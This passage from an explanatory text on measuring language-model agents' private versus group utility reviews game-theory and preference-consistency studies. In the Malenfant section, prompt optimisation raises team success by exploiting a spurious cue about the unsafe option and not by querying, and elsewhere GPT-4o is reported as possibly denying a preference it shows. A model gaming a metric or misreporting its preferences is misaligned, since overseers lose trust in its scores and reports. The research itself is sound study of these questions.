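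If a prompt is worded in terms of how well an action "serves the group", it leaves the model to interpret whether the other agents take the same action. An operator can remove the ambiguity by adding either "assuming the other nine carry on as planned" or "if all ten agents did the same".

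## Tests in games where the payoffs are known

In a game with known payoffs, a researcher can compute private and group utility for every outcome and check a model's answers against them. A group score of 8 for waiting until night can't be checked this way, because nobody knows exactly what waiting is worth to the ten users. The table shows Chicken, a standard two-player game, with the payoffs that Kwon, Xie and colleagues gave a language model in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023).

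| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose action 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Player 1 chooses action 1, player 2 action 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Player 1 chooses action 2, player 2 action 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both choose action 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule is to maximize the total, the top three outcomes tie. If it is to maximize the lower of the two payoffs, only the top one is right. If it is to choose equal payoffs, the top and bottom outcomes both satisfy it, even though both players get nothing in the bottom one.

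Some researchers ask a model to judge the outcomes of a game with known payoffs by a stated objective, which is close to giving it a scoring rule. Others have the model play and record its moves. A wrong judgement shows that the model misapplied the rule, but an unexpected move is harder to interpret, because the model may have miscalculated, weighed something besides its own payoff, or predicted that the other players would do something unusual.

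### Judging outcomes by a stated objective

Kwon and colleagues wanted an easier way to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, decide which outcomes met an objective, so they didn't have to write a formula for the reward. Outcomes that met the objective got a reward of 1, and all others got 0.

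They used Chicken and three other well-known games (Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma) with four objectives:

- total welfare, the largest sum of payoffs
- equality, the same payoff for both players
- Rawlsian fairness, the largest minimum payoff
- Pareto-optimality, which means that neither player can gain without the other losing

The model received a prompt listing the four outcomes of a game with their payoffs, and had to identify which outcomes satisfied the objective. It also had to complete a definition of the objective and reason step by step. For comparison, with a "no objective" prompt, the model only had to say which options the two players should select. An answer counted as correct if it contained no wrong outcome, even if it left out some right ones.

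GPT-3 was right 61 percent of the time on average when the objective was stated, compared with 19 percent when it was not. Picking at random would have scored about 12.5 percent. The model defined three of the objectives correctly but confused Rawlsian fairness with the payoff a player can guarantee against a hostile opponent. Even when it defined an objective correctly, it did not always apply the definition correctly to the four outcomes.

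These games appear in many textbooks, so the model might have remembered the answers. Kwon and colleagues checked this by scrambling the games: they kept the four pairs of payoffs but attached them to different pairs of actions. Stating the objective raised accuracy by 48 percentage points in the usual arrangement and by 36 in the scrambled one. Familiarity therefore probably helped, but most of the gain remained without it.

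The agents trained on these rewards did better than the judgements themselves, partly because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome, not all of them. These agents picked a correct outcome 88 percent of the time, against 54 percent for agents trained without an objective. The task was also easier than playing the game, since the agent chose the moves of both players. The accuracy figures measure only whether the agent followed the rule, not whether the rule was good, so an agent trained for equality would count as correct in Chicken if it settled on the outcome where both players get nothing.

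The same researchers also tried changing words in a negotiation game, where GPT-3 judged from three examples whether an agent had been "stubborn". Replacing the word with synonyms such as "obstinate" and the rare "froward" lowered its accuracy from 97 to 91 percent. Changing or removing the explanations attached to the examples lowered it to 79 percent. This test covered only one objective and one model. The researchers had also tuned their matrix-game prompt on Battle of the Sexes before testing it on all four games, so other wordings of that prompt could well give lower figures.

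Newer models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether five recent models could tell which of two actions had the higher payoff. Each was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, so the 61 percent figure is a poor guide to how well a current model reads a payoff table. But the recent studies, which mostly record the moves models make, show that a model can do the arithmetic correctly and still act as if it had not.

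### The same game in larger and smaller numbers

As with scores, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the action with the highest V unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this scaling changes language models' choices.

In one test, two copies of the same model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. In each round, both players choose Option A or Option B and receive a penalty, which they are told in the prompt to keep low. If both choose B, each gets 2. If both choose A, each gets 6. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. In any single round, a player gets a lower penalty by choosing A, whatever the other chooses, but both do better if they both choose B than if they both choose A, so B counts as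 cooperation.

They multiplied these penalties by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also told each player, in one sentence, that it was either cooperative or selfish. With ten multipliers, six models, five languages, four persona combinations and ten repetitions, this made 12,000 games.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate (multiplier) | Highest cooperation rate (multiplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 45% (1) |
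| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% (0.01) | 68% (5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% (1,000) | 87% (0.25) |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% (100) | 49% (0.1) |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (0.01) | 91% (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% (1,000) | 65% (0.1) |

Every model's cooperation rate changed with the multiplier by more than chance would explain, but the effect differed between models. Han and colleagues averaged the cooperation rate for each combination of model, language and multiplier. The multiplier alone explained 4.3 percent of the variation between these averages, while its interaction with the model, meaning the part of its effect that differs from one model to another, explained 19.1 percent. An operator therefore cannot correct for the size of the numbers with the same adjustment for every model. When the researchers left Grok out of the five models in their main results, the multiplier's overall effect was no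 longer distinguishable from chance, although each of the other four models still changed its behaviour.

Most of the models already showed the effect in the first round, when the players had seen only the instructions and the payoffs. So it cannot come entirely from the two players reacting to each other.

The multiplier also changed the effect of the personas. At the two smallest multipliers, where no printed penalty is above 1, five of the six models cooperated more when told that they were selfish. At larger multipliers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched to the expected pattern. Qwen never did, and over all the games it cooperated 7 percent of the time as a "cooperative" player and 80 percent as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the story doesn't make clear whether a cooperative prisoner cooperates with the other prisoner or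 with the interrogator. "How well this serves the group" is ambiguous in the same way if the prompt doesn't say who belongs to the group.

The theory predicts no change only if the penalties are all a player cares about. The interrogation story and the persona don't change with the multiplier, so a player that gives them some weight could reasonably act differently when the penalties are tiny. Models may also process 0.06 differently from 6 because they split the two numbers into different pieces of text. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It recorded moves rather than scores, but an operator whose prompt lists costs in dollars still has reason to check that the model chooses the same action when they are in cents.

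### Best responses in a game of shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which cooperation is sometimes bad for the group as well as the player. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their savings with probability p.

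If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/2, and below that the group is better off on average if nobody contributes. At p = 0.1, for example, each player would keep an average of 36 units instead of 20.

When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Luna gave nothing when the risk was zero, but the other four models still contributed. Contributing at zero risk helps nobody, so no value of λ can justify it.

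How often a group reached its target is a poor measure of how well it did. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and groups of Grok 4.20 both reached it every time, but the expected payoff was 20 units per player for Gemini and only 5 for Grok, which kept contributing to a pool that was already full. A group score whose anchors mention only the target would be the same for both.

The researchers then placed one model beside five scripted partners and computed the model's best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The pool fills without the model if the partners always give 4, and the model can't fill it alone if they always give 0. In both cases any contribution lowers the model's own payoff and the group's total, yet no model kept all its units. The models played exactly the best response in 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 that response happened to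 be the equal share.

Contributing early in the game may be reasonable, because a model has no information that its partners follow a script. That uncertainty doesn't justify contributing after the result is certain. With partners who always gave 4, Grok contributed an average of 16.2 units after the pool was full, and Qwen 8.1. The other three models averaged 1.1 or less. Some of these contributions may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed past contributions but not the running total.

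A best response for the player alone is not always the best action for a player who also cares about the others. Suppose the five partners each contribute their equal share and the risk is 0.3. If the model contributes 20 units, it ends up with 20 and the group ends up with 120. If it contributes nothing, it ends up with 28 on average and the group with 98. The weighted values are 20 + 100λ and 28 + 70λ, so contributing is better once λ is above 8/30, or about 0.27. At a risk of 0.1, contributing nothing would leave the model with 36 units and the group with 126 on average, so it is better at every λ. The models contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain this, but it could not explain the contributions at zero risk.

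The original prompt did not give the players a goal. Huynh and colleagues first replaced its moral language with neutral terms, which made little difference at zero risk. They then added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, the average contribution fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen. At a risk of 0.1, Claude and Gemini still gave about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded clearly to the level of risk, giving 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9. The researchers did not test a sentence that made the group's payoff the goal, so the drop may come from stating any goal or from stating a selfish one.

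In separate calls, the models were also asked which plan had the higher average payoff: contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but kept contributing the same amount. For such models, the outcome depends on whether code acts on the stated values or the model picks the action itself. With six copies of a model at a risk of 0.1, acting on the correct answers would leave each player with 36 units on average instead of about 20.

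### Paying to protect someone else

In Malenfant's game, the conflict between private and group utility depends on a query cost, k. Two agents each choose from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying k and giving up a question of its own worth 0.35. It can then post a warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice and another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

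If both agents query, each gets 0.65 − k. If both answer their own questions, each gets 0.35, so querying is better for the pair when k is below 0.30. But if only one agent queries, the other still receives the warning and can answer its own question, getting 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, which is more than 0.65 − k when k is above 0.15. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, each agent gains by not querying, but both are worse off if neither queries than if both do.

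GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40, which is close to what is best for the pair. Claude Opus 4.8 always queried when it was free and did so 13 percent of the time at 0.40, while team success, the share of games in which both agents chose correctly, fell from 93 percent to zero. Above a cost of 0.30, the pair earns more without querying, so a fall in team success there is not a failure. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, had no team success at any cost, even though it queried 56 percent of the time when it was free. Team success also requires the agent that queries to pass the warning on and the other agent to use it.

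In these games, an agent's decision depends on what it expects the other agent to do. Malenfant removed this uncertainty in a second experiment by scripting the partner so that the team succeeded if and only if the agent queried. Success was now worth a total of 1, and Malenfant varied the agent's share, α. Querying lowers the agent's payoff by 0.35 + k, so a self-interested agent should query only when α is greater than 0.35 + k.

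Sol switched at almost exactly this point, with an average threshold error of 0.013 across nine query costs. The average error was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Opus. But Opus queried in 46 percent of the decisions where querying lowered its own payoff, and Fable did so in 98 percent, although both had identified the more profitable action every time. Some of their written explanations mentioned the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

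Choices like these put a lower limit on λ. Counting only the reward for team success, a query gives α to the agent and 1 − α to its partner. An agent that maximizes V should therefore query when

α + λ(1 − α) > 0.35 + k.

Suppose the agent's share is 0.3 and the query cost is 0.25. Querying costs 0.60 and returns 0.30, so an agent that queries must have a λ above 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Repeating this for other shares and costs would narrow the estimate, but it might not apply in another setting. In the full game, Fable queried only 6 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15. It may have assigned a low probability to the other agent querying too, or weighted the two payoffs differently.

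Team success is also an unreliable sign that agents have helped each other. Malenfant used GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a score, on the prompts of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while querying fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new prompts included an instruction to avoid the option with the highest visible value, because that was always the unsafe one in these games. Team success dropped to 12.5 percent when Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option unrelated to its value, and to zero when he made the lowest-valued option the unsafe one. One of three rewritten prompts for Opus relied on querying, and with that prompt the team still succeeded every time under both changes.

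### From choices back to preferences

A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, may expect the others to fail, or may not have thought ahead to the last round. In the shared-risk game, a contribution costs 2 units now and pays off only at the end. An agent with a high λ that considers only the current round will act like a selfish one, so an estimate of λ that assumes perfect planning will be too low.

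In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to separate these causes with their Preference-Behavior Model. One part is a utility function that weights the agent's own payoff, the others' payoffs, inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The other part describes how the agent turns this utility into a move, and allows for an agent that gives later rounds less weight, sometimes looks only one step ahead, chooses inconsistently between good actions, tends to repeat its last move or occasionally moves without regard to value.

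For an agent that plans ahead, the value of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δ·V(s′)].

Here ΔU is the immediate change in utility, s′ is the situation after the move, and V(s′) is the value of playing optimally from there. (This V is not the weighted score of two objectives.) E is the average over possible outcomes, given an assumption about how the partner plays. The discount factor δ ranges from 0, where the agent considers only the immediate change, to 1, where it counts later rounds in full. The researchers estimate δ and the other behavioural parameters together with the preference weights, choosing the values that best explain the observed moves.

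To vary the preferences in a controlled way, the researchers give the models 24 personas that prioritize the four things differently. Under each persona, the models play a public goods game, a shared-risk game and a game in which players draw on a common resource. They also complete 15 established tests that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences such as generosity or dislike of inequality. The researchers can then compare the weights they infer with the persona's priorities, and check whether the weights from one setting predict choices in another.

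Abels and colleagues report that the inferred weights broadly reflected the priorities in the personas, though this varied between models, games and kinds of preference. A version that allowed for imperfect decisions predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning. A model fitted to one game also helped to predict moves in the others. Preferences measured with the 15 tests, however, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, so an operator who measures a model's concern for others with a questionnaire may not be able to rely on the result in a shared task. The match with the personas is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may not hold the values its persona describes.

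Another way to start from a known preference is to train a model toward one, as Lu and colleagues did with the *homo moralis* utility. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, this utility makes exact predictions, and so does a weight λ on the sum of both players' payoffs:

| What the agent does | Weight κ on "what if both did this?" | Weight λ on the sum of payoffs |
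|---|---|---|
| Always defects | below 1/3 | below 1/4 |
| Cooperates only with a player who cooperates | between 1/3 and 1/2 | between 1/4 and 2/3 |
| Always cooperates | above 1/2 | above 2/3 |

Either formula can explain all three patterns, so we can't tell from this game which formula describes a trained agent. We can tell from Hi-Lo, because if the other player uses the slow queue, only an agent with κ above 1/2 still picks the fast one. A formula that fits the choices in one game may therefore predict the wrong action in another.

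### What the games leave out

In all of these games the prompt supplies the payoffs or the rules for computing them, so the model doesn't have to predict how much a night backup will delay a job or how badly a user needs a result. Such predictions are a large part of scoring a real action, and a model that reads payoff tables perfectly may still be bad at them. Malenfant's hidden unsafe option is closer to a real task because the agent lacks a fact it needs, but the agent can buy that fact at a stated price.

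The games are also short. Kwon and colleagues' matrix games end after one move, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and the shared-risk game last ten rounds. Agents that share a machine for months can build reputations or take turns, which changes what a selfish agent should do.

Even new studies may use games that models already know. Huynh and colleagues' original prompt called its game a collective-risk social dilemma, and a model may have read that a good player in such games contributes a fair share. Removing the name and the moral language barely changed the average contributions of four of the five models at low and high risk. The name is therefore unlikely to explain those models' contributions, but a model could still recognize the game from its rules. Unfamiliar games with randomly drawn payoffs would be a stronger test.

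The formula for V needs the ratings from 0 to 10 to have the right spacing, but neither the matrix-game judgements nor the moves show whether they do. The judgements only sort outcomes into those that meet an objective and those that do not, and the moves show only which action a model preferred. Known payoffs would make the spacing easy to check. If three outcomes give a group totals of 4, 6 and 12, the gaps between their group scores should be in the ratio 1 to 3.

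## Tests of whether the scores agree with each other and with behaviour

Nobody knows the payoffs of most real actions, so researchers can't check a model's scores against the correct values. They can still check whether one utility function reproduces all of the model's answers, and whether the model acts as that function predicts.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues argued that the answers are consistent with each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and had 23 language models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about a sample and kept adding pairs whose estimated utilities were still close.

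They then fitted utilities to the choices with a statistical model called Thurstonian, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

If a model picks x 84 percent of the time, the gap between the two averages is one standard deviation of the difference. At 98 percent, the gap is about two standard deviations. If the model always picks x, that pair only shows that the gap is large, and its size has to be estimated from comparisons with other outcomes.

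Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways, and nearly all of the measures improved with the models' scores on MMLU, a general exam for language models. Stronger models had clearer preferences after averaging over the two orders in which the options were presented. They also had fewer cycles. The largest models produced a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of triples, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. Stronger models' fitted utilities also better predicted choices left out of the fit.

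Under the utility axioms, the utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its prizes. Another test measured the gap between the two, which shrank as models became stronger. This is better evidence about the spacing of the scores than the absence of preference cycles, which concerns only their order.

These results support the idea of a stable order, but the test was fairly easy because the outcomes differed so widely in value. The list included both a gift of $10 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, so few triples from it are hard to rank. Candidate actions such as "run half now" and "wait until night" are much closer in value. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to Bradley–Terry also applies to the distances between scores here, because the Thurstonian model too produces a large gap when one outcome is regularly chosen over another.

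Small errors in the spacing between utilities can greatly change the exchange rates calculated from them. To compare quantities, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U = a·ln(N) + b, where N might be a number of lives saved. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. On these curves, a utility difference of d corresponds to a ratio of e^(d/a) between quantities. If a is 0.5, an error of 0.5 in the estimated utility changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7. The evidence therefore supports the direction of such a preference better than it supports the ratio of ten to one.

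### What averaging can hide

Even the strongest models in that study sometimes chose the same letter, "A" or "B", when the order of the two outcomes was swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, since the models had to pick a letter and had no other way to indicate a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict new choices much better.

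*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what averages of this kind can conceal. The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles made 21 pairs. The researchers used stories from six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, so each model answered 12 sets of comparisons. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

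In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. That is far more than chance would produce, since 21 coin tosses give a ranking without cycles only about once in 400 tries. The model followed one ranking with a probability of at least 90 percent on every pair in only 8 sets. In 13 sets, its choices could have come from a mixture of several rankings. GPT-5.2's answers fitted a single ranking most often, in 10 of its 12 sets.

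The rankings were much less stable. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, it almost inverted the ranking from xAI's Grok.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models had a ranking without cycles, and these rankings were almost identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. The invented probabilities below show how the average of two sets can produce a ranking that neither set has.

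| Preference | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full job over half | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Half over waiting | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Full job over waiting | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first set, the full job beats half the job, half the job beats waiting, and waiting beats the full job. The second set has a cycle in the opposite direction. The averages rank the full job first, half the job second and waiting last.

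This does not refute Mazeika and colleagues. Wasson and colleagues averaged over different stories as well as different orders, and a model might reasonably rank disloyalty differently in a mild case and a severe one. Some of the reversals may also be ties that the model broke by position. The five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable. But an agent usually makes one decision about one set of candidates, so an operator needs to know whether the ranking is stable for that set, which an average over many sets can't show.

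### Building a consistent choice from inconsistent answers

A program can also make the answers consistent. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A choice function takes the available options and returns the best one, or several if they tie. It is rational if a single ranking, possibly with ties, could produce all its choices.

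Both methods have the model compare every pair of options in both orders and allow the answer that neither is better. The first gives points for wins and ties as Qin and colleagues did, but leaves options with equal totals tied. The second draws an arrow from each option to every option that it beats or ties with. If arrows lead from x to y and back, directly or through other options, the method puts x and y in the same group and treats all members of that group as equally good.

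Suppose a model gives these answers about the four actions on the shared machine:

- The full job beats half and giving up the slot.
- Half beats waiting and giving up the slot.
- Waiting beats the full job.
- Giving up the slot beats waiting.

The full job and half of it have two points each and the other two actions have one, so the first method returns the full job and half as equally good. In the second method, the arrows run from the full job to half, to giving up the slot, to waiting and back to the full job, so all four actions tie. If only the full job and waiting are available, the first method returns the full job because it has more points, although the model ranked waiting above it. The second method returns both. Any consistent rule has to contradict or ignore some of the answers in a cycle, so the consistency of its choices is not evidence about the model.

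Karnysheva and colleagues mainly want to preserve ties. Someone who wants protection from rain may not mind whether an assistant suggests an umbrella or a raincoat, but an assistant with a strict ranking will always suggest the same one. False distinctions do more harm when a program combines two objectives. If two actions are equally good for the group but the model ranks one higher, that false distinction can outweigh a real difference in private utility. However, both methods return only an order, not cardinal scores.

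### Two ways of asking for a price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues at Cornell University tested the size of the gaps. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), they study systems that give a model a description of what a person wants, ask it for numbers on the person's behalf and fit a utility function to the answers. They used two kinds of question, both answered in dollars:

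- An item query describes one item, such as a flight, without a price. It asks for the most that the person would pay.
- An offer-pair query describes two items with their prices. It asks how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent. A positive answer means the second offer is better and could cost more; a negative one means it would have to become cheaper.

If U(x) is the dollar value of item x, an offer of x at price p is worth U(x) − p. The answer to an item query should then be U(x). For a second offer of y at price q, the answer to the offer-pair query should be

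[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The hypothesis is that one function U reproduces the average answer to every query. U gives each item its own value, with no restriction on how that value depends on flight time, airline or anything else. Because the hypothesis concerns averages, noise in single answers doesn't count against it.

In an invented example, a traveller can take an eight-hour flight for $250 or a five-hour flight for $400. In separate item queries, the model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $300 for the slow flight and $480 for the fast one. The slow offer is worth $50 more than it costs and the fast offer $80 more, so the fast offer is better by $30. In the offer-pair query, however, the model's output is −$20, which means the fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to match the slow one. The two answers are $50 apart, or 15 percent of the average price of $325, and they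 favour different flights.

The pair-against-item test measures this kind of disagreement. The direct-against-path test uses only offer-pair queries. Suppose there is also a medium flight of six and a half hours for $320, and the model gives −$5 for each step, from slow to medium and from medium to fast. The steps add up to −$10, but the direct answer from slow to fast was −$20, a disagreement of $10, or 3 percent of the average price.

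Ford and colleagues also searched for the values that best fit all the answers together. For the two item queries and the direct comparison in the example, these values are about $317 for the slow flight and $463 for the fast one. The fit is off by about $17 on each of the three answers, which is 5 percent of the average price. Two ways of asking can therefore disagree by 15 percent when the residual error is 5 percent.

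The researchers wrote 300 queries about flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person's preferences for each domain. For example, one traveller mainly wanted a low fare and another a short trip. Sixty queries asked about a single item and 240 about a pair of offers. Six models answered every query 15 times in separate calls, giving 4,500 answers per model.

The first three columns of figures show the average error left after fitting the best values, as a percentage of price. The next two show how often each test found a disagreement larger than chance would explain.

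| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Direct against path | Pair against item | Reversed preference, pair against item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
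| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Ford and colleagues tested each model on the nine combinations of domain and description, and no model passed all nine tests. After a correction for multiple testing, five models failed every test and Qwen failed four. The errors were 1.6 to 6.1 percent of price for flights and apartments and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question disagreed in 41.7 to 87.5 percent of comparisons.

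The last column shows how often the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers and neither answer was likely to be due to noise. This happened in one to six of the 48 comparisons for each model (2.1 to 12.5 percent). In those cases, switching from one kind of question to the other would have changed which offer an agent chose.

Qwen had low rejection rates, but its remaining errors were as large as those of other models, and for hotels they were the largest. The low rates therefore do not make it the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which makes a systematic disagreement harder to detect with 15 answers. An operator comparing models should look at the size of the disagreement as well as the number of failed tests.

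The high figures for hotels also need careful interpretation, because the hotel and flight tests differed. The flight tests had 19 adjustable values to explain 38 average answers, while the hotel tests had only 3 for 23, so fitting could reduce the disagreement much less for hotels. The hotel offers were also more extreme, with ratings from half a star to five stars and prices from $100 to $1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues do not claim that models understand hotels less well than flights.

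A smaller test divided one change, such as a longer flight, into more and more steps. Every model's path disagreed with its direct answer more with 16 steps than with 2. The average disagreement rose from 5.8 to 11.6 percent of price for GPT-5.5 and from 8.3 to 36.2 percent for GPT-OSS. Adding up many small comparisons is therefore a risky way to measure a large difference, although the test covered only four paths and the errors did not always increase when steps were added.

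The audit assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person at any price. This may not hold for a renter on a tight budget, so some of the disagreement could reflect a reasonable preference that the hypothesis rules out. Such a preference would less easily explain disagreements between direct and path answers, because all the queries in that test ask for a change in price. The researchers also used only one wording for each kind of question.

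People are inconsistent too, as Ford and colleagues point out. The amount they say they would pay depends on how the question is asked. A designer therefore needs to know whether a model is less consistent than the people whose judgements it replaces. The audit collected no human answers, so it can't make that comparison. It also doesn't show which kind of question comes closer to what the person wants.

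### A stable order with unstable gaps

Mazeika and colleagues' results and Ford and colleagues' results can both be right, because a stable order doesn't imply stable magnitudes. Suppose a model always prefers a five-star hotel to a three-star hotel, and a three-star hotel to a one-star hotel. Its preferences have no cycles, and a fitted utility function would predict all its choices. The model could still value the step from three stars to five at $80 in answer to one question and $200 in answer to another.

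The audit fits this explanation. Answers to the two kinds of question disagreed about the size of the difference in up to 87.5 percent of comparisons, but clearly disagreed about which offer was better in at most 12.5 percent. The studies also differ in that Mazeika and colleagues used a single kind of question about the model's own preferences, while Ford and colleagues combined two kinds of question about someone else's.

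Unstable gaps between scores may do little harm when an agent only needs the best action on one objective, but they matter more when the program weighs two. On the shared machine, halving the gaps between the group scores at λ = 0.4 made the agent run the full job instead of half of it.

An operator can run a similar test on ratings from 0 to 10. The model scores each action separately, then estimates in a new call how many points better one action is than another. If it scores waiting at 8 and doing half the job at 6 but estimates that waiting is 4 points better, the two scales don't agree. Ratings have no external unit like the dollar, so the comparison prompt would need to repeat the anchors.

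### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Scores that are consistent with each other may not predict what a model will do. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. More than 60 percent of the time, the largest models named the option to which they had given the highest utility. The models were still stating a choice, so the result shows that the preferences carry over to a different question format, but it does not show that they carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

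In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the utility fits with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The lowest accuracy for any model and type of outcome was 0.889.

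The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each task, three LLM judges who did not see the outcomes compared a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third.

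The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of a model and a task showed a clear benefit. A larger difference in utility did not raise the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not change it.

Zhou and Ackerman ran controls to check that the judges could detect better work and that the models could produce it.

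| Change in the prompt | How often the changed version won | Combinations with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| A harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% | none expected |

A sentence asking for effort improved the text, which shows that the models were not already doing their best. Promising a harmful outcome made the text worse, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals, so the promised result could affect quality. The confidence interval allows for a small effect of preferences, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for effort.

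Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it. It is also possible that the models behaved like a conscientious translator, who does equally good work for every client unless the client's purpose is harmful. Under either reading, the ranking does not predict effort. The researchers did not test the strongest models available, and writing quality is only one kind of behaviour in which a preference could appear.

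This finding matters little if code picks the highest-scoring action and an ordinary program carries it out, but it matters more if the model that scored the actions also has to carry out the chosen one. A model that scores "help the other users reschedule their jobs" a 9 may do it no better than an action it scored 3.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

We can infer a preference from an action only if we know what the agent believed. A model that diagnoses a patient as ill may consider illness likely, or it may consider illness unlikely but regard a missed case as very harmful. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations for medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

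In one call, a model estimated the probability p that the patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The expected cost of each choice is:

- diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × the cost of a missed case
- defer: a fixed cost

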